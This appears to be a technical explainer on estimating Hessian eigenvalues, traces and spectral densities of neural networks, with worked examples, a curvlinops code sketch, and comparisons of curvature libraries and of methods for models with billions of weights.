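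Rounding errors can make Lanczos find the same eigenvalue more than once. In exact arithmetic, subtracting the components along the latest two vectors makes each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On a computer, small errors build up, and the vectors lose this property once a Ritz value has converged to an extreme eigenvalue. The direction already found then reappears in the new vectors, and T ends up with two or more eigenvalues close to a number where H has only one. The extra copies are called ghost eigenvalues. They have little effect on a sharpness reading, but they would inflate a count of the network's large eigenvalues.

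Full re-orthogonalisation prevents ghosts by subtracting the new vector's components along every earlier vector at each step. The program must store all the vectors, and the total time spent on the subtractions grows with the square of the number of steps. Ghorbani and colleagues used this method for 90 steps. For a model with 7 billion weights at four bytes each, 90 vectors would take 2.5 terabytes, compared with 84 gigabytes for the three vectors that the basic algorithm keeps.

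Experts disagree about whether Lanczos needs re-orthogonalisation. *Randomized matrix-free quadrature for spectrum and spectral sum approximation* (Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru, 2022) lists several earlier works that call Lanczos too unstable to use without it. The paper argues that Lanczos without re-orthogonalisation still tends to do better than the main rival methods for estimating how eigenvalues are distributed. Ghost copies of an eigenvalue matter less for this purpose because they share the weight that belongs to the one true eigenvalue.

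### Estimating the trace

Hutchinson's method estimates the trace with random vectors called probes. It draws a probe z whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability and computes zᵀHz, which is the sum of Hᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ over every pair of weights. The diagonal terms add up to the trace because zᵢ² is always 1. Each off-diagonal term is as likely to be positive as negative, so these terms average to zero over many probes.

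On the example Hessian, the probe (1, 1) gives 6 and (1, −1) gives 2, while reversing every sign in a probe leaves its value unchanged. The average is 4, the correct trace. Each probe is off by 2, so the variance is 4. This agrees with the formula for K probes in Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), *Stochastic Estimation of the Layer-wise Hessian Trace for Monitoring Neural-network Training*:

variance = (2/K)(‖H‖² − sum of squared diagonal entries).

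‖H‖² is the sum of the squared entries of H, which equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues. In the example, ‖H‖² is 10 and the squared diagonal entries add up to 8, so one probe has variance 2 × (10 − 8) = 4.

The variance also depends on the type of probe, and Epperly and colleagues give formulas for two alternatives to random signs. Probes with normally distributed entries have variance 2‖H‖²/K, which is 20 for one probe in the example. Probes drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius √n have a variance that depends on how far the eigenvalues lie from their average, and here it is 2. Random signs work best when the diagonal entries are large compared with the rest, and spherical probes work best when the eigenvalues are close together. Normally distributed probes always have a higher variance than spherical ones and never a lower one than random signs, so the survey advises against them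 for this purpose.

With any of these probes, the typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of probes K, so one more decimal digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many products. The error also depends on the spectrum. With ten probes, the typical error could be up to 45% if a single positive eigenvalue made up the whole trace, but at most 4.5% if the trace came from 100 equal eigenvalues.

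Using more probes cannot reduce the noise that comes from measuring on a mini-batch. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh define a critical number of probes, at which the noise from the probes equals the noise from the mini-batch. For two image networks trained with batches of 128, this number was between 5 and 10. They recommend using this number for monitoring, since more probes on the same batch add little.

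One set of products can also give a separate trace for every layer, because summing zᵢ(Hz)ᵢ over one layer's weights estimates that layer's share. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh warn that when a network uses a weight more than once, as convolutional layers do, code that treats each use as a separate weight leaves out the curvature between the uses. The earlier network with output w² and target 1 uses its weight twice, and its true curvature at w = 1 is 4. Treating the two uses as separate weights gives each a curvature of 1, so the estimated trace is 2.

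### When the trace is close to zero

Large positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel and leave a trace of zero, as with the saddle ½(100x² − 100y²). The spread between probes may reveal this. On the loss 3xy, for example, half of the sign probes give 6 and half give −6. But the saddle's Hessian is diagonal, so every sign probe returns exactly 0 and the spread doesn't reveal the cancellation.

The average of ‖Hz‖², the squared length of the products already computed, is ‖H‖², in which negative eigenvalues count as much as positive ones. For 3xy, both probes give 18. Dividing by the number of weights, 2, and taking the square root gives 3, the root mean square of the eigenvalues. For the saddle, the same calculation gives 100. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh recommend reporting the root mean square alongside the trace for layers whose trace is close to zero.

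A very rough estimate of ‖H‖ is enough to catch the problem, and getting one takes few probes. Epperly and colleagues show that with two normally distributed probes, the chance of underestimating ‖H‖ by a factor of ten or more is below 1% for any matrix.

### Hutch++

A handful of large eigenvalues can cause most of the noise in Hutchinson's method. Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2020), in *Hutch++*, deal with these separately. Their algorithm divides its products into thirds:

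1. Multiply H by random-sign vectors, and find a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the results. These vectors roughly cover the directions with the largest eigenvalues.
2. Multiply H by each of these vectors, and compute the part of the trace that lies along them exactly.
3. Use Hutchinson's method for the rest, after removing from each probe its components along the same vectors.

For a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, the number of matrix-vector products needed for a relative error ε grows as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for Hutchinson's method. Epperly and colleagues give a guarantee with explicit constants for a version that uses normally distributed or spherical probes. To reach a typical error of 1%, this version needs at most 507 products, while Hutchinson's method could need 20,000 in the worst case. For a typical error of 10%, the corresponding numbers are 57 and 200.

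With very few products, Hutch++ can be less accurate than ordinary sign probes. Suppose it uses one product for each step on the example Hessian. If the first random vector is (1, 1), step 2 gives 3 and step 3 adds 0 or 2. If the first vector is (1, −1), step 2 gives 1 and step 3 adds 0 or 6. The four possible answers are 3, 5, 1 and 7, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 5. Averaging three ordinary sign probes would give a variance of 4/3. Epperly and colleagues describe a refinement that rescales every probe in step 3 to a fixed length after the components are removed. Step 3 then adds 1 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the answer is always 4.

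The program also needs enough memory to store all the vectors from step 1. The 1% guarantee requires 201 of them, which take up 5.6 terabytes for a model with 7 billion weights.

The relative guarantee holds for the Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices, but not for a Hessian with negative eigenvalues. For such a Hessian, Epperly and colleagues bound the absolute error in terms of the eigenvalues that the first step could not capture. When the trace is near zero, this error can be many times larger than the trace. However, Meyer and colleagues found that Hutch++ outperformed Hutchinson's method in their experiments on matrices of this kind.

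Hutch++ also requires the user to decide how to divide the products between the steps. A newer method, XTrace, avoids this choice by using every random vector for both purposes in turn. In a comparison by Epperly and colleagues on a matrix from quantum physics, XTrace was more accurate than Hutch++ when the eigenvalues fell off quickly. When they fell off slowly, plain Hutchinson was already accurate to three digits, and the more complex methods improved on it little.

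### Estimating the spectral density

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature extends the Lanczos algorithm from finding a few eigenvalues to estimating their whole distribution. It runs m Lanczos steps from a random probe vector and computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the tridiagonal matrix T. Each eigenvalue of T, called a Ritz value, is a point on the eigenvalue axis, weighted by the square of the first entry of its eigenvector. The method averages the results over several probes and smooths the points into a curve.

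In the example, with the probe (1, 0), T has eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Their squared first entries are both ½, so the method puts half of the weight at 3 and half at 1, which is the exact density. The weights work because each measures how much of the probe lies along an eigenvector, and a random probe is, on average, spread evenly over all the eigenvectors.

On a small matrix, the result from a single probe may be far from that average. The sign probe (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the example Hessian, so Lanczos stops after one step and puts all the weight at the eigenvalue 3. The probe (1, −1) likewise puts all the weight at 1, and averaging the two results gives the correct weights. On a network with millions of weights, each probe overlaps with a huge number of eigenvectors, and the random differences between probes mostly cancel.

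The weight that a single probe gives an isolated eigenvalue typically varies by more than the eigenvalue's true share, so the position of an isolated peak is much more reliable than its height.

Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru (2021), in *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation*, proved how many steps and probes are enough for a given accuracy. They measure the error as the average distance the estimated eigenvalues would have to move to match the true ones. For a network with ten million weights, 121 steps from a single probe keep this distance below 10% of the spectrum's width, with 99% probability. For 1%, 1,201 steps from one probe are enough. Because this guarantee covers every symmetric matrix, real networks may need far fewer steps.

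Ghorbani and colleagues checked the method on a network with 15,910 weights, small enough to compute all the eigenvalues directly. With the amount of smoothing they chose, 80 steps matched the exact result for a given probe to about 14 decimal places. Less smoothing would have required more steps. They settled on 90 steps and 10 probes. Each step needs a product over the full data set, so the procedure takes 900 products. For ResNet-18, an image network trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, a single probe took about half as long as training the network, so at that rate ten probes would take about five times as long as training.

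*Make the most of what you have* (2025) points out that a single run can estimate the sum of any function of the eigenvalues. In the example, the weights of ½ at 1 and 3 give an average eigenvalue of 2 and an average squared eigenvalue of 5. Multiplying these averages by 2, the number of network parameters, gives the trace, 4, and ‖H‖², 10. The disadvantage compared with Hutch++ and XTrace is that greater accuracy requires both more probes and more Lanczos steps.

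## Which software computes these quantities, and how do the libraries differ?

Most open-source libraries for measuring curvature work with PyTorch. PyHessian, Deep Curvature, hessian-eigenthings and curvlinops compute the eigenvalues, trace or spectral density of the Hessian at fixed weights. BackPACK, ViViT and Cockpit compute curvature from the backward pass that training already runs. Landscaper uses the Hessian's eigenvectors to plot the loss around a solution.

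### Measuring a network at fixed weights

PyHessian works only with the Hessian. It computes the largest eigenvalues by power iteration, the trace by Hutchinson's method and the spectral density by stochastic Lanczos quadrature, and it can split the work across several machines. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using the statistics of the current mini-batch, and Yao and colleagues used PyHessian to test the popular explanation that this helps training by making the loss smoother. Removing batch normalisation raised the Hessian trace in image networks with 32 and 38 layers, as that explanation predicts, but lowered it in a 20-layer network.

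The Deep Curvature package is built on the Lanczos algorithm. *MLRG Deep Curvature* (2019) describes its tools for plotting a network's curvature and loss surface, and its optimisers, which divide the gradient's component along each Hessian eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. The tests of these optimisers include training VGG-16, an image network, on the CIFAR-100 image set.

Noah Golmant and four colleagues published hessian-eigenthings in 2018, and Golmant rewrote it as version 1.0 in 2026. It now computes eigenvalues of the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix and the empirical Fisher by Lanczos or power iteration, their traces by Hutch++, and their spectral densities by stochastic Lanczos quadrature. Users can restrict a measurement to some of the weights, such as those in the attention layers. The package page lists 1.0.0a5, an alpha release, so the interface may still change. Programs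 written for the old interface need version 0.0.2.

The library curvlinops supports the most matrices: the Hessian, Gauss-Newton, Monte Carlo Fisher and empirical Fisher, as well as K-FAC, EKFAC and their inverses. It also estimates traces, diagonals and spectral densities. Anaconda's *curvlinops-for-pytorch* page dates version 3.0.1 to January 2026, three months after 3.0.0.

Dangel and colleagues timed curvlinops on ResNet50, an image network with 26 million weights, and nanoGPT, a language model with 124 million. A Hessian-vector product took 4.5 to 5.5 times as long as a gradient and needed 3 to 4.5 times the memory. The usual time is two to four gradients, and curvlinops was slower partly because it used only reverse mode and did not compile its code. Gauss-Newton and Fisher products were generally faster, though not by the factor of two that an earlier study had found. Computing the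 K-FAC matrices took as long as 1.5 to 2.5 gradients, and each product after that took as long as 0.1 to 0.2 gradients.

If each product takes as long as five gradients, a Lanczos run of 20 products on one batch takes about as long as 100 training gradients. Running it every 1,000 steps would slow training by roughly 10%.

Language models often need a change of settings before their curvature can be computed. For nanoGPT, Dangel and colleagues had to turn off PyTorch's fast attention code for some matrices because PyTorch could not differentiate it twice. hessian-eigenthings' *Analyze a HuggingFace model* similarly advises loading Hugging Face models with the slower "eager" attention.

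### A matrix that only multiplies vectors

curvlinops is built around the linear operator, an object that wraps a matrix-vector product so that other programs can use it like a matrix. SciPy, the standard Python library for scientific computing, has an interface for such objects, and its eigensolver `eigsh` accepts any object that follows this interface, including curvlinops operators.

This sketch for version 3.0.1 computes the five largest Hessian eigenvalues of a network with 705 weights:

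```python
import torch
from torch import nn
from scipy.sparse.linalg import eigsh
from curvlinops import HessianLinearOperator

torch.manual_seed(0)
model = nn.Sequential(nn.Linear(20, 32), nn.Tanh(), nn.Linear(32, 1))
X, y = torch.randn(128, 20), torch.randn(128, 1)
data = list(zip(X.split(32), y.split(32)))   # four batches of 32

params = list(model.parameters())
H = HessianLinearOperator(model, nn.MSELoss(), params, data)
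top = eigsh(H.to_scipy(), k=5, which="LA", return_eigenvectors=False)
print("sharpness:", top.max())
```

The setting `which="LA"` selects the largest eigenvalues by value. The default, `"LM"`, selects the largest by magnitude and could return large negative eigenvalues instead of the sharpness. Replacing `HessianLinearOperator` with `GGNLinearOperator` would give the eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix, with the rest of the program unchanged. The development version of curvlinops takes the weights as a dictionary instead of a list, so the `params` line becomes `dict(model.named_parameters())` in that version.

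SciPy's `eigsh` implements a restarted form of Lanczos, which limits how many vectors it stores. The matrix-vector products can run on a GPU, but SciPy keeps the stored vectors, about 20 by default, in the computer's main memory. For nanoGPT's 124 million weights, these vectors would take up about 10 gigabytes.

Operators can also be combined. To multiply a vector by the preconditioned Hessian, for example, an engineer can rescale the vector by Adam's divisors, apply the Hessian operator and rescale the result. An engineer who wants only the Hessian doesn't need a curvature library. *Hessian eigenvector computation for PyTorch models* shows how to wrap a handwritten Hessian-vector product in SciPy's interface and pass it to `eigsh`.

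### Safeguards against wrong readings

Leaving dropout on can make a curvature reading biased as well as noisy. Suppose a network has one weight w, input 1 and loss ½(mw − y)², where dropout sets m to 0 or 2 with equal probability. The curvature is m², which is either 0 or 4 and averages 2, but with dropout off it is 1. Averaging many products would reduce the noise but not the bias.

When batch normalisation is in training mode, each example's output depends on the other examples in its batch, so reshuffling the data changes the matrix. A data loader that drops the last incomplete batch also changes the matrix if it drops different examples on each pass.

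To catch these problems, curvlinops computes the loss, the gradient and a matrix-vector product twice when the user creates an operator, and checks that the results match. Dangel and colleagues say that this catches most of them. The check is on by default, but users may switch it off because it takes extra passes over the data.

Scaling errors are harder to notice because the result still looks plausible. Suppose ten examples come in batches of 3, 3, 3 and 1, with curvature 1 on the first nine and 11 on the last. The average curvature is 2, but averaging the four batch results equally gives 3.5, because the last example gets a quarter of the weight instead of a tenth. The operators in curvlinops correct for batch size automatically, so changing how the data is split does not change the product.

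The measured curvature also depends on how the loss is scaled. hessian-eigenthings' *Custom loss functions* notes that summing the loss over a batch instead of averaging it multiplies the Hessian by the batch size. With a batch of 128, the reported sharpness would be 128 times too high to compare with the limit 2/η for a run trained on the average loss. PyTorch's `MSELoss` omits the usual factor of ½ and, by default, averages over the outputs, so for a network with ten outputs the curvature is one fifth of what ½‖f − y‖² would give.

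Developers check for such errors on problems with known answers. For a linear network with two outputs and a summed square loss, the Hessian is 2(I ⊗ XᵀX), where X holds the inputs. An example on the curvlinops reference page *Linear operators* builds this matrix and confirms that the operator gives the same product with a random vector. The library's K-FAC tests use special cases in which the approximation equals the exact layer blocks, because a wrong constant in one of K-FAC's two small matrices would otherwise be easy to miss.

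Version 1.0 of hessian-eigenthings includes tests against the known Hessians of linear and logistic regression and against curvlinops. The tests on linear and logistic regression would not catch a program that computed the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian, or the reverse, because the two are equal when a model's outputs are linear in its weights. Comparing two libraries on a nonlinear network would expose that mistake, but not an error in the PyTorch routines that both use.

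### Cross-entropy with large vocabularies

A general-purpose program multiplies a vector by Q, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the model's outputs, by differentiating the loss twice. For Hugging Face language models, hessian-eigenthings' *Loss functions* instead provides an exact formula for this product under cross-entropy loss, which needs only the predicted probabilities and the vector. The library's Gauss-Newton operator uses the formula automatically.

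Even so, four texts of 1,024 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 produce 410 million outputs, and each array of that size takes 1.6 gigabytes. A straightforward implementation creates several such arrays for intermediate results. Golmant therefore added a kernel, a small GPU program, that combines the steps into one operation to avoid storing every intermediate array. The formula applies only to the loss's part of the calculation, so the two passes through the network, one forward and one backward, take as long as before.

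The corresponding helper for TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, returns an ordinary loss function without this formula.

### Curvature from the training step

BackPACK extends PyTorch's backward pass to return quantities beyond the average gradient, including gradients for individual examples, their variance and the diagonal of the curvature matrix. According to Schneider and colleagues, gradient statistics add little overhead. Computing the exact diagonal takes more work, about C extra backward passes for a ReLU classifier with C classes. This is manageable for 10 classes but impractical for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. BackPACK can instead estimate the diagonal from sampled labels, by default using one sample and therefore one extra pass.

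ViViT, which works with BackPACK, computes Gauss-Newton eigenvalues and eigenvectors without power iteration or Lanczos. For a mini-batch of N examples and a network with C outputs, the Gauss-Newton matrix can be written as VVᵀ, where V has one row per weight and NC columns. Its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of VᵀV, which has only NC rows and columns. For 128 images and 10 classes, VᵀV is a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix that takes up 6.6 megabytes regardless of the number of weights, so ordinary software can compute all its eigenvalues at once. They are exact for that batch but only an estimate for the full data set.

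The method's main limit is the number of outputs. A batch of 4,096 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 would give VᵀV about 205 million rows. ViViT can reduce this number by using fewer examples or sampled labels, or treat blocks of layers separately.

### Cockpit's instruments and their overhead

Cockpit uses BackPACK to show curvature alongside other readings while a network trains. Its twelve instruments come in three settings, each of which includes everything in the one before:

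| Setting | Instruments added |
|---|---|
| Economy | Alpha (where each step lands in the valley); Distance (from the initial weights); UpdateSize; GradNorm; NormTest, InnerTest and OrthoTest (how far the gradients of single examples scatter around their average); GradHist1d (histogram of gradient entries) |
| Business | TICDiag (curvature compared with gradient noise); HessTrace |
| Full | HessMaxEV (the sharpness); GradHist2d (histogram of weights against gradient entries) |

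Alpha requires no matrix-vector products. It comes from a parabola fitted to the losses and gradients at the two ends of a step, and it places the step on a scale where −1 is the starting point, 0 is the valley floor and 1 is the point at the same height on the opposite side. In the two-weight valley, a step along x with η = 0.019 has an alpha of 0.9. With η = 0.021, alpha is 1.1, so the loss is higher after the step than before it. In a real run, the losses and gradients at the two ends come from different mini-batches, which makes alpha noisy. Schneider and colleagues accepted this noise because they had decided that no instrument should require evaluating the model again on another batch.

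In tests on a small 10-class image classifier, trained on a GPU without momentum, instruments that used only gradients added at most about 25% to the time for each step. Those based on the Hessian's diagonal added less than 100%, because the GPU could run the ten extra backward passes in parallel. The business setting, which combines several instruments, made training take 140% longer when it ran at every step. The separate overheads of its instruments add up to more than 200%, but the instruments share much of their computation.

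Unlike the other quantities, the sharpness is slow to compute because its Hessian-vector products must run one after another. For this reason, Schneider and colleagues left it out of their chart of each quantity's overhead. Even so, the full setting caused no major slowdown when it ran every 64th step, and any setting run about once per epoch, or full pass through the data, added almost no overhead. Cockpit can also take readings at logarithmically spaced steps, so that most fall early in the run.

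These figures come from networks far smaller than today's language models. Storing a separate gradient for each of 32 examples in nanoGPT would take about 16 gigabytes. Cockpit reduces memory use by summarising each layer and then discarding data that is no longer needed.

### Landscaper and the shape of the surrounding loss

Curvature describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of a solution. *Landscaper* (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a package that also samples the loss further away. It computes a few of the top Hessian eigenvectors, usually two to five, and evaluates the loss on a grid along them. With eleven points per direction, the grid requires 121 evaluations for two directions and 161,051 for five, so it can take much longer to compute than the eigenvectors.

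Landscaper reports the Hessian trace and a new score, the saddle-minimum average distance (SMAD). To compute SMAD, it measures the climb from each low point on the grid to the saddle that connects it to a neighbouring basin. It divides this climb by the full range of losses, multiplies the result by the share of grid points in the low point's own basin, and averages these products. A basin whose climb is 20% of the range and which covers 30% of the points has a product of 0.06. Lower scores mean a smoother landscape.

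The package has handled image networks, models that predict molecular properties, and training checkpoints of the language model BERT. In one BERT run, SMAD fell between steps 20,000 and 40,000 while the Hessian trace rose, so the two measurements are not interchangeable. Evidence that SMAD is reliable is still limited. Adding skip connections to a 20-layer image network, a change known to smooth the loss, lowered the mean SMAD about fortyfold. But without skip connections, SMAD varied so much between random seeds that its standard deviation exceeded its mean.

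### Options in JAX

JAX users have fewer ready-made packages but need them less, because one line, `jax.jvp(jax.grad(loss), (w,), (v,))`, computes a forward-over-reverse Hessian-vector product, and JAX can compile it. Lineax provides linear operators for solving systems of equations in JAX. CoLA supports both JAX and PyTorch and has a worked example that analyses the Hessian of the image network ResNet-18.

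*Hessian analysis with JAX (2025)* proposes using JAX even for models built in other frameworks. The user converts each model into a few standard objects, including its loss function, and passes them to a shared JAX program that computes the eigenvalues. The reasoning is that this program should stay the same across models because memory use and numerical precision are the hardest parts to get right. The conversion can still introduce errors, since a small mismatch would produce accurate eigenvalues for a slightly different network.

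### Objections to the linear-operator design

The first of three drawbacks that Dangel and colleagues list for their own design is repeated work. An optimiser that rescales gradients with K-FAC's version of the empirical Fisher needs only one forward and backward pass to compute both the gradient and K-FAC. If a separate operator computes K-FAC, it may need a second pass, which doubles the computation. As a partial remedy, their paper suggests that optimisers that already estimate curvature export the estimate as an operator, and they implemented this for two such optimisers. This helps only if the optimiser estimates the matrix the engineer wants to monitor. Plain gradient descent doesn't estimate curvature, so measuring sharpness during training still requires new matrix-vector products.

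They also worry that hiding the mathematics makes it easier to use the wrong matrix. A library can offer many options, which require expert knowledge, or a single version, which may not suit the task. They reply that users at least no longer have to write the code themselves, which is true, but the risk of misuse remains. The K-FAC operator is an example. By default, it samples one label per example, and it supports only linear and two-dimensional convolutional layers. In the development version, the default method silently gives wrong results if a network calls the same layer more than once. The documentation includes a warning and describes a second method that handles this case, but a user who saw a plausible number would have no reason to look there.

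The third drawback is that some applications need direct access to part of a matrix, such as one layer's block. The library now includes a worked example for this, listed in curvlinops' *Code samples*.

### Choosing a library

| Library | Matrices | Main output | Best suited to | Version or year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyHessian | Hessian | Top eigenvalues, trace, density | Reproducing earlier studies of image networks | 2019 |
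| Deep Curvature | Hessian and related matrices | Lanczos spectra, loss plots | Image networks | 2019 |
| hessian-eigenthings | Hessian, Gauss-Newton, empirical Fisher | Top eigenvalues, trace, density | Hugging Face and TransformerLens models | 1.0.0a5 (alpha) |
| curvlinops | All of these, plus Monte Carlo Fisher, K-FAC and EKFAC | Operators for any solver; trace, diagonal, density | Comparing matrices on one GPU | 3.0.1 (January 2026) |
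| BackPACK | Curvature diagonals | Per-example gradients, variances | Small classifiers during training | 2020 |
| ViViT | Gauss-Newton | Exact eigenvalues for a batch | Classifiers with few outputs | 2023 |
| Cockpit | Hessian, partly approximated | Twelve live instruments | Debugging small networks | 2021 |
| Landscaper | Hessian | Loss grids, trace, SMAD | Comparing finished models | 2026 |

For most PyTorch models that fit on one GPU, curvlinops is the best starting point because it has a determinism check and supports a range of matrices. Someone studying a Hugging Face language model may prefer hessian-eigenthings for its ready-made loss functions, but should record the exact version because the release is still an alpha. Models split across several GPUs need other tools, such as *HessFormer* (2025) or the finite-difference option in hessian-eigenthings. For live monitoring, it is simplest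 to save the weights at intervals and measure the curvature at each save on a fixed set of examples, so that changes in the readings come from the network, not the data.

The earlier network with two one-weight layers is a good first test for any library. With both weights at 0.5, no biases, and an input and target of 1, multiplying the Hessian of PyTorch's `MSELoss` by (1, 0) should return (0.5, −1), and the eigenvalues should be 1.5 and −0.5. Eigenvalues of 0.75 and −0.25 would mean the loss includes a factor of ½. Eigenvalues of 1 and 0 would mean the program is computing the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the Hessian.

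## How is curvature measured on models with billions of weights?

The usual way to compute a Hessian-vector product is to differentiate the gradient a second time, which works well on one GPU. The hessian-eigenthings documentation page *Operators* recommends this method for models of up to about 7 billion weights. Larger models need several GPUs, which causes problems for the method.

Engineers often split a large model with Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), a PyTorch method in which each GPU permanently stores only a slice, or shard, of the weights. Just before a layer runs, the GPUs exchange shards so that each briefly holds the whole layer. After the backward pass they add up their gradients, and each keeps the part for its own shard. Automatic differentiation does not record this last exchange, so a second backward pass can't trace the gradient back to the weights. PyTorch's documentation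 warns that FSDP does not work with double backward passes.

Attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different tokens, is another obstacle. As with nanoGPT, engineers have to replace PyTorch's fast attention code, which doesn't support second derivatives, with a slower version that uses more memory.

Solvers such as Lanczos multiply the computation because they need many matrix-vector products, one after another. For 70 billion weights, even the three vectors that basic Lanczos keeps take 840 gigabytes.

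### HessFormer

*HessFormer* keeps the second backward pass but splits the model differently, using a Hugging Face setting that places whole layers on different GPUs. Hugging Face designed this setting for running models, not training them, but it leaves the record of operations intact. *HessFormer* also switches off the fast attention kernel. The GPUs take turns computing their layers, so eight GPUs provide eight times the memory of one but little extra speed.

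Diego Granziol, who wrote the package, checked it by training a model with 1.5 billion weights on one large GPU and on four smaller ones. The losses differed by about 10⁻⁶, and the Hessian spectra were nearly identical.

HessFormer runs Lanczos without re-orthogonalisation to save memory. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, this produced several ghost eigenvalues (spurious copies of real ones) after 25 steps, so Granziol advises using fewer than 20 steps and often used 10 for the largest models. Ten steps give only ten Ritz values, which make up the whole estimated spectrum of a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, these values ranged from −82,222 to 21,408, with almost all the spectral weight on one value near zero. Granziol reports 24 GPU-hours per Hessian-vector product, or 480 for 20 products.

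### Two ordinary gradients

Granziol and Juarev avoid the second backward pass altogether. They use a two-sided version of the earlier gradient-difference method, with one ordinary gradient taken a short distance ε on either side of the current weights:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε,

where v has length 1. With sharded weights, the procedure is:

1. Each GPU adds εv to its own shard of the weights, in place.
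2. The GPUs compute an ordinary gradient over the chosen data.
3. Each GPU subtracts 2εv from its shard, which moves the weights to θ − εv.
4. The GPUs compute a gradient over the same data and subtract it from the first.
5. Each GPU adds εv to its shard to restore the weights, and divides its part of the difference by 2ε.

Each GPU ends up with its own shard of Hv, so none needs the whole vector. FSDP handles both gradients as it does in training, and the fast attention kernels work because the method uses only first derivatives. For each dot product in Lanczos, each GPU computes the sum for its own shard, and the GPUs then add up these single numbers.

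Shifting the weights in place saves memory, but rounding can leave them slightly different from their original values. hessian-eigenthings offers the same method but restores the weights from a saved copy, which takes as much memory as the weights themselves. It currently supports multiple GPUs only when each holds a full copy of the model. Its documentation lists support for sharded weights as planned for version 1.1.

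### Choosing the size of the shift

Granziol and Juarev call their products exact, but two kinds of error affect them. A Taylor expansion of the gradient shows the first:

∇L(θ ± εv) = g ± εHv + (ε²/2)a ± (ε³/6)b + …,

where a and b are the second and third derivatives of the gradient along v. Subtracting one version from the other cancels g and a, and dividing by 2ε leaves Hv + (ε²/6)b. The extra term is the truncation error, which grows as ε².

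The second is rounding error. A computer stores each gradient with a relative error u, which is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic. As ε shrinks, the difference between the two gradients shrinks too, but their rounding errors stay the same size. Dividing by ε magnifies those errors to about u‖g‖/ε. The total error is therefore roughly

ε²‖b‖/6 + u‖g‖/ε.

Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives the best value, ε = (3u‖g‖/‖b‖)^(1/3). Granziol and Juarev omit the factor of 3, which makes ε about 31% smaller.

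For example, the loss w⁴ at w = 1 has gradient 4 and curvature 12, and b is 24. The method returns 12 + 4ε², with a rounding error of about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷/ε:

| ε | Truncation error | Rounding error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.000005 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.00005 | 0.00045 |
| 0.0039 (best) | 0.00006 | 0.00012 | 0.00018 |
| 0.001 | 0.000004 | 0.00048 | 0.00048 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000004 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |

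Language models often compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which u is about 0.004. The best ε in this example is then 0.125, and the error is 0.19, or 1.6% of the curvature. The hessian-eigenthings guide *Numerical stability* similarly estimates noise of about 1% per product in this format, and three to five times that error in eigenvalues from re-orthogonalised Lanczos. That is accurate enough to follow a trend in sharpness, but for precise eigenvalues the guide recommends 64-bit arithmetic on a smaller problem.

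If ‖g‖ and ‖b‖ are equal, the formula gives an ε of about 0.007 in 32-bit arithmetic, and Granziol and Juarev recommend a range of 10⁻³ to 10⁻². But smaller values worked better when they measured the spectrum of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, on the Pile, its public training data set. Isolated large eigenvalues appeared clearly only when ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻² and at 10⁻⁵, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

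The failure at 10⁻² probably comes from truncation. If ‖b‖ is a thousand times ‖g‖, the best ε is ten times smaller than the estimate that treats them as equal. The failure at 10⁻⁵ may come from rounding of the shifted weights, which the formula leaves out. Since v has length 1, the shift in a typical weight is ε divided by the square root of the number of weights. For 160 million weights and ε = 10⁻⁵, this is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Near 0.02, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a weight of that size would round back to its old value. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the shift is about four times the gap.

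The best ε therefore depends on the model, and an engineer should repeat the measurement at several values and trust only the eigenvalues that barely change. The length of v also matters, because the Hessian code in hessian-eigenthings uses v as given, while the Gauss-Newton code rescales it to length 1 before shifting the weights. A trace probe with entries of +1 and −1 would move a model with 7 billion weights about 84,000 times as far as a unit vector would, so the caller needs to rescale it.

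### Timings and the cost of a full spectrum

Each product takes about as long as two gradients. On Qwen-0.6B, a language model with 600 million weights, Granziol and Juarev timed one product on 160 sequences of 1,024 tokens. It took 12.40 seconds on one GPU and 2.16 seconds on eight, a speedup of 5.7 times. For a model that fits on one GPU, sharding it is slower than giving each GPU a full copy. They roughly estimate the slowdown at 35% for a deep language model on eight GPUs.

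On a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and eight GPUs, the new method took 22.21 seconds per matrix-vector product, compared with 89.57 seconds for HessFormer. It also used a batch of 80 sequences instead of 32, so if each time covers one batch, it was about ten times as fast per sequence. In tests on two smaller models, the rest of the Lanczos algorithm added less than 2% to the time of the products.

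A full spectral density still takes a lot of computation. Ten probes of 100 Lanczos steps each need 1,000 products, or 2,000 gradient evaluations. For the 32-billion-weight model, this would take about six hours at 22.21 seconds per product. If each gradient used as much data as a training step, measuring the spectrum every 1,000 steps would triple the computation for the run. A single probe with ten steps needs only 20 gradients, which would add 2% at the same interval, but it gives only rough estimates of the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

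Memory is the other constraint, because re-orthogonalising a 100-step run requires storing 100 vectors, which take 12.8 terabytes for 32 billion weights at four bytes each. Storing them in bfloat16 would halve this. On Pythia-160M, doing so while keeping the dot products in 32 bits hardly changed the spectrum, although it slightly blurred the largest eigenvalues at ε = 10⁻³.

The amount of data needed is less clear. Using 30 times as much text from the Pile made little difference to the Pythia-160M spectrum. In HessFormer's tests, which used a different model and news text, the number of large eigenvalues increased with sample size.

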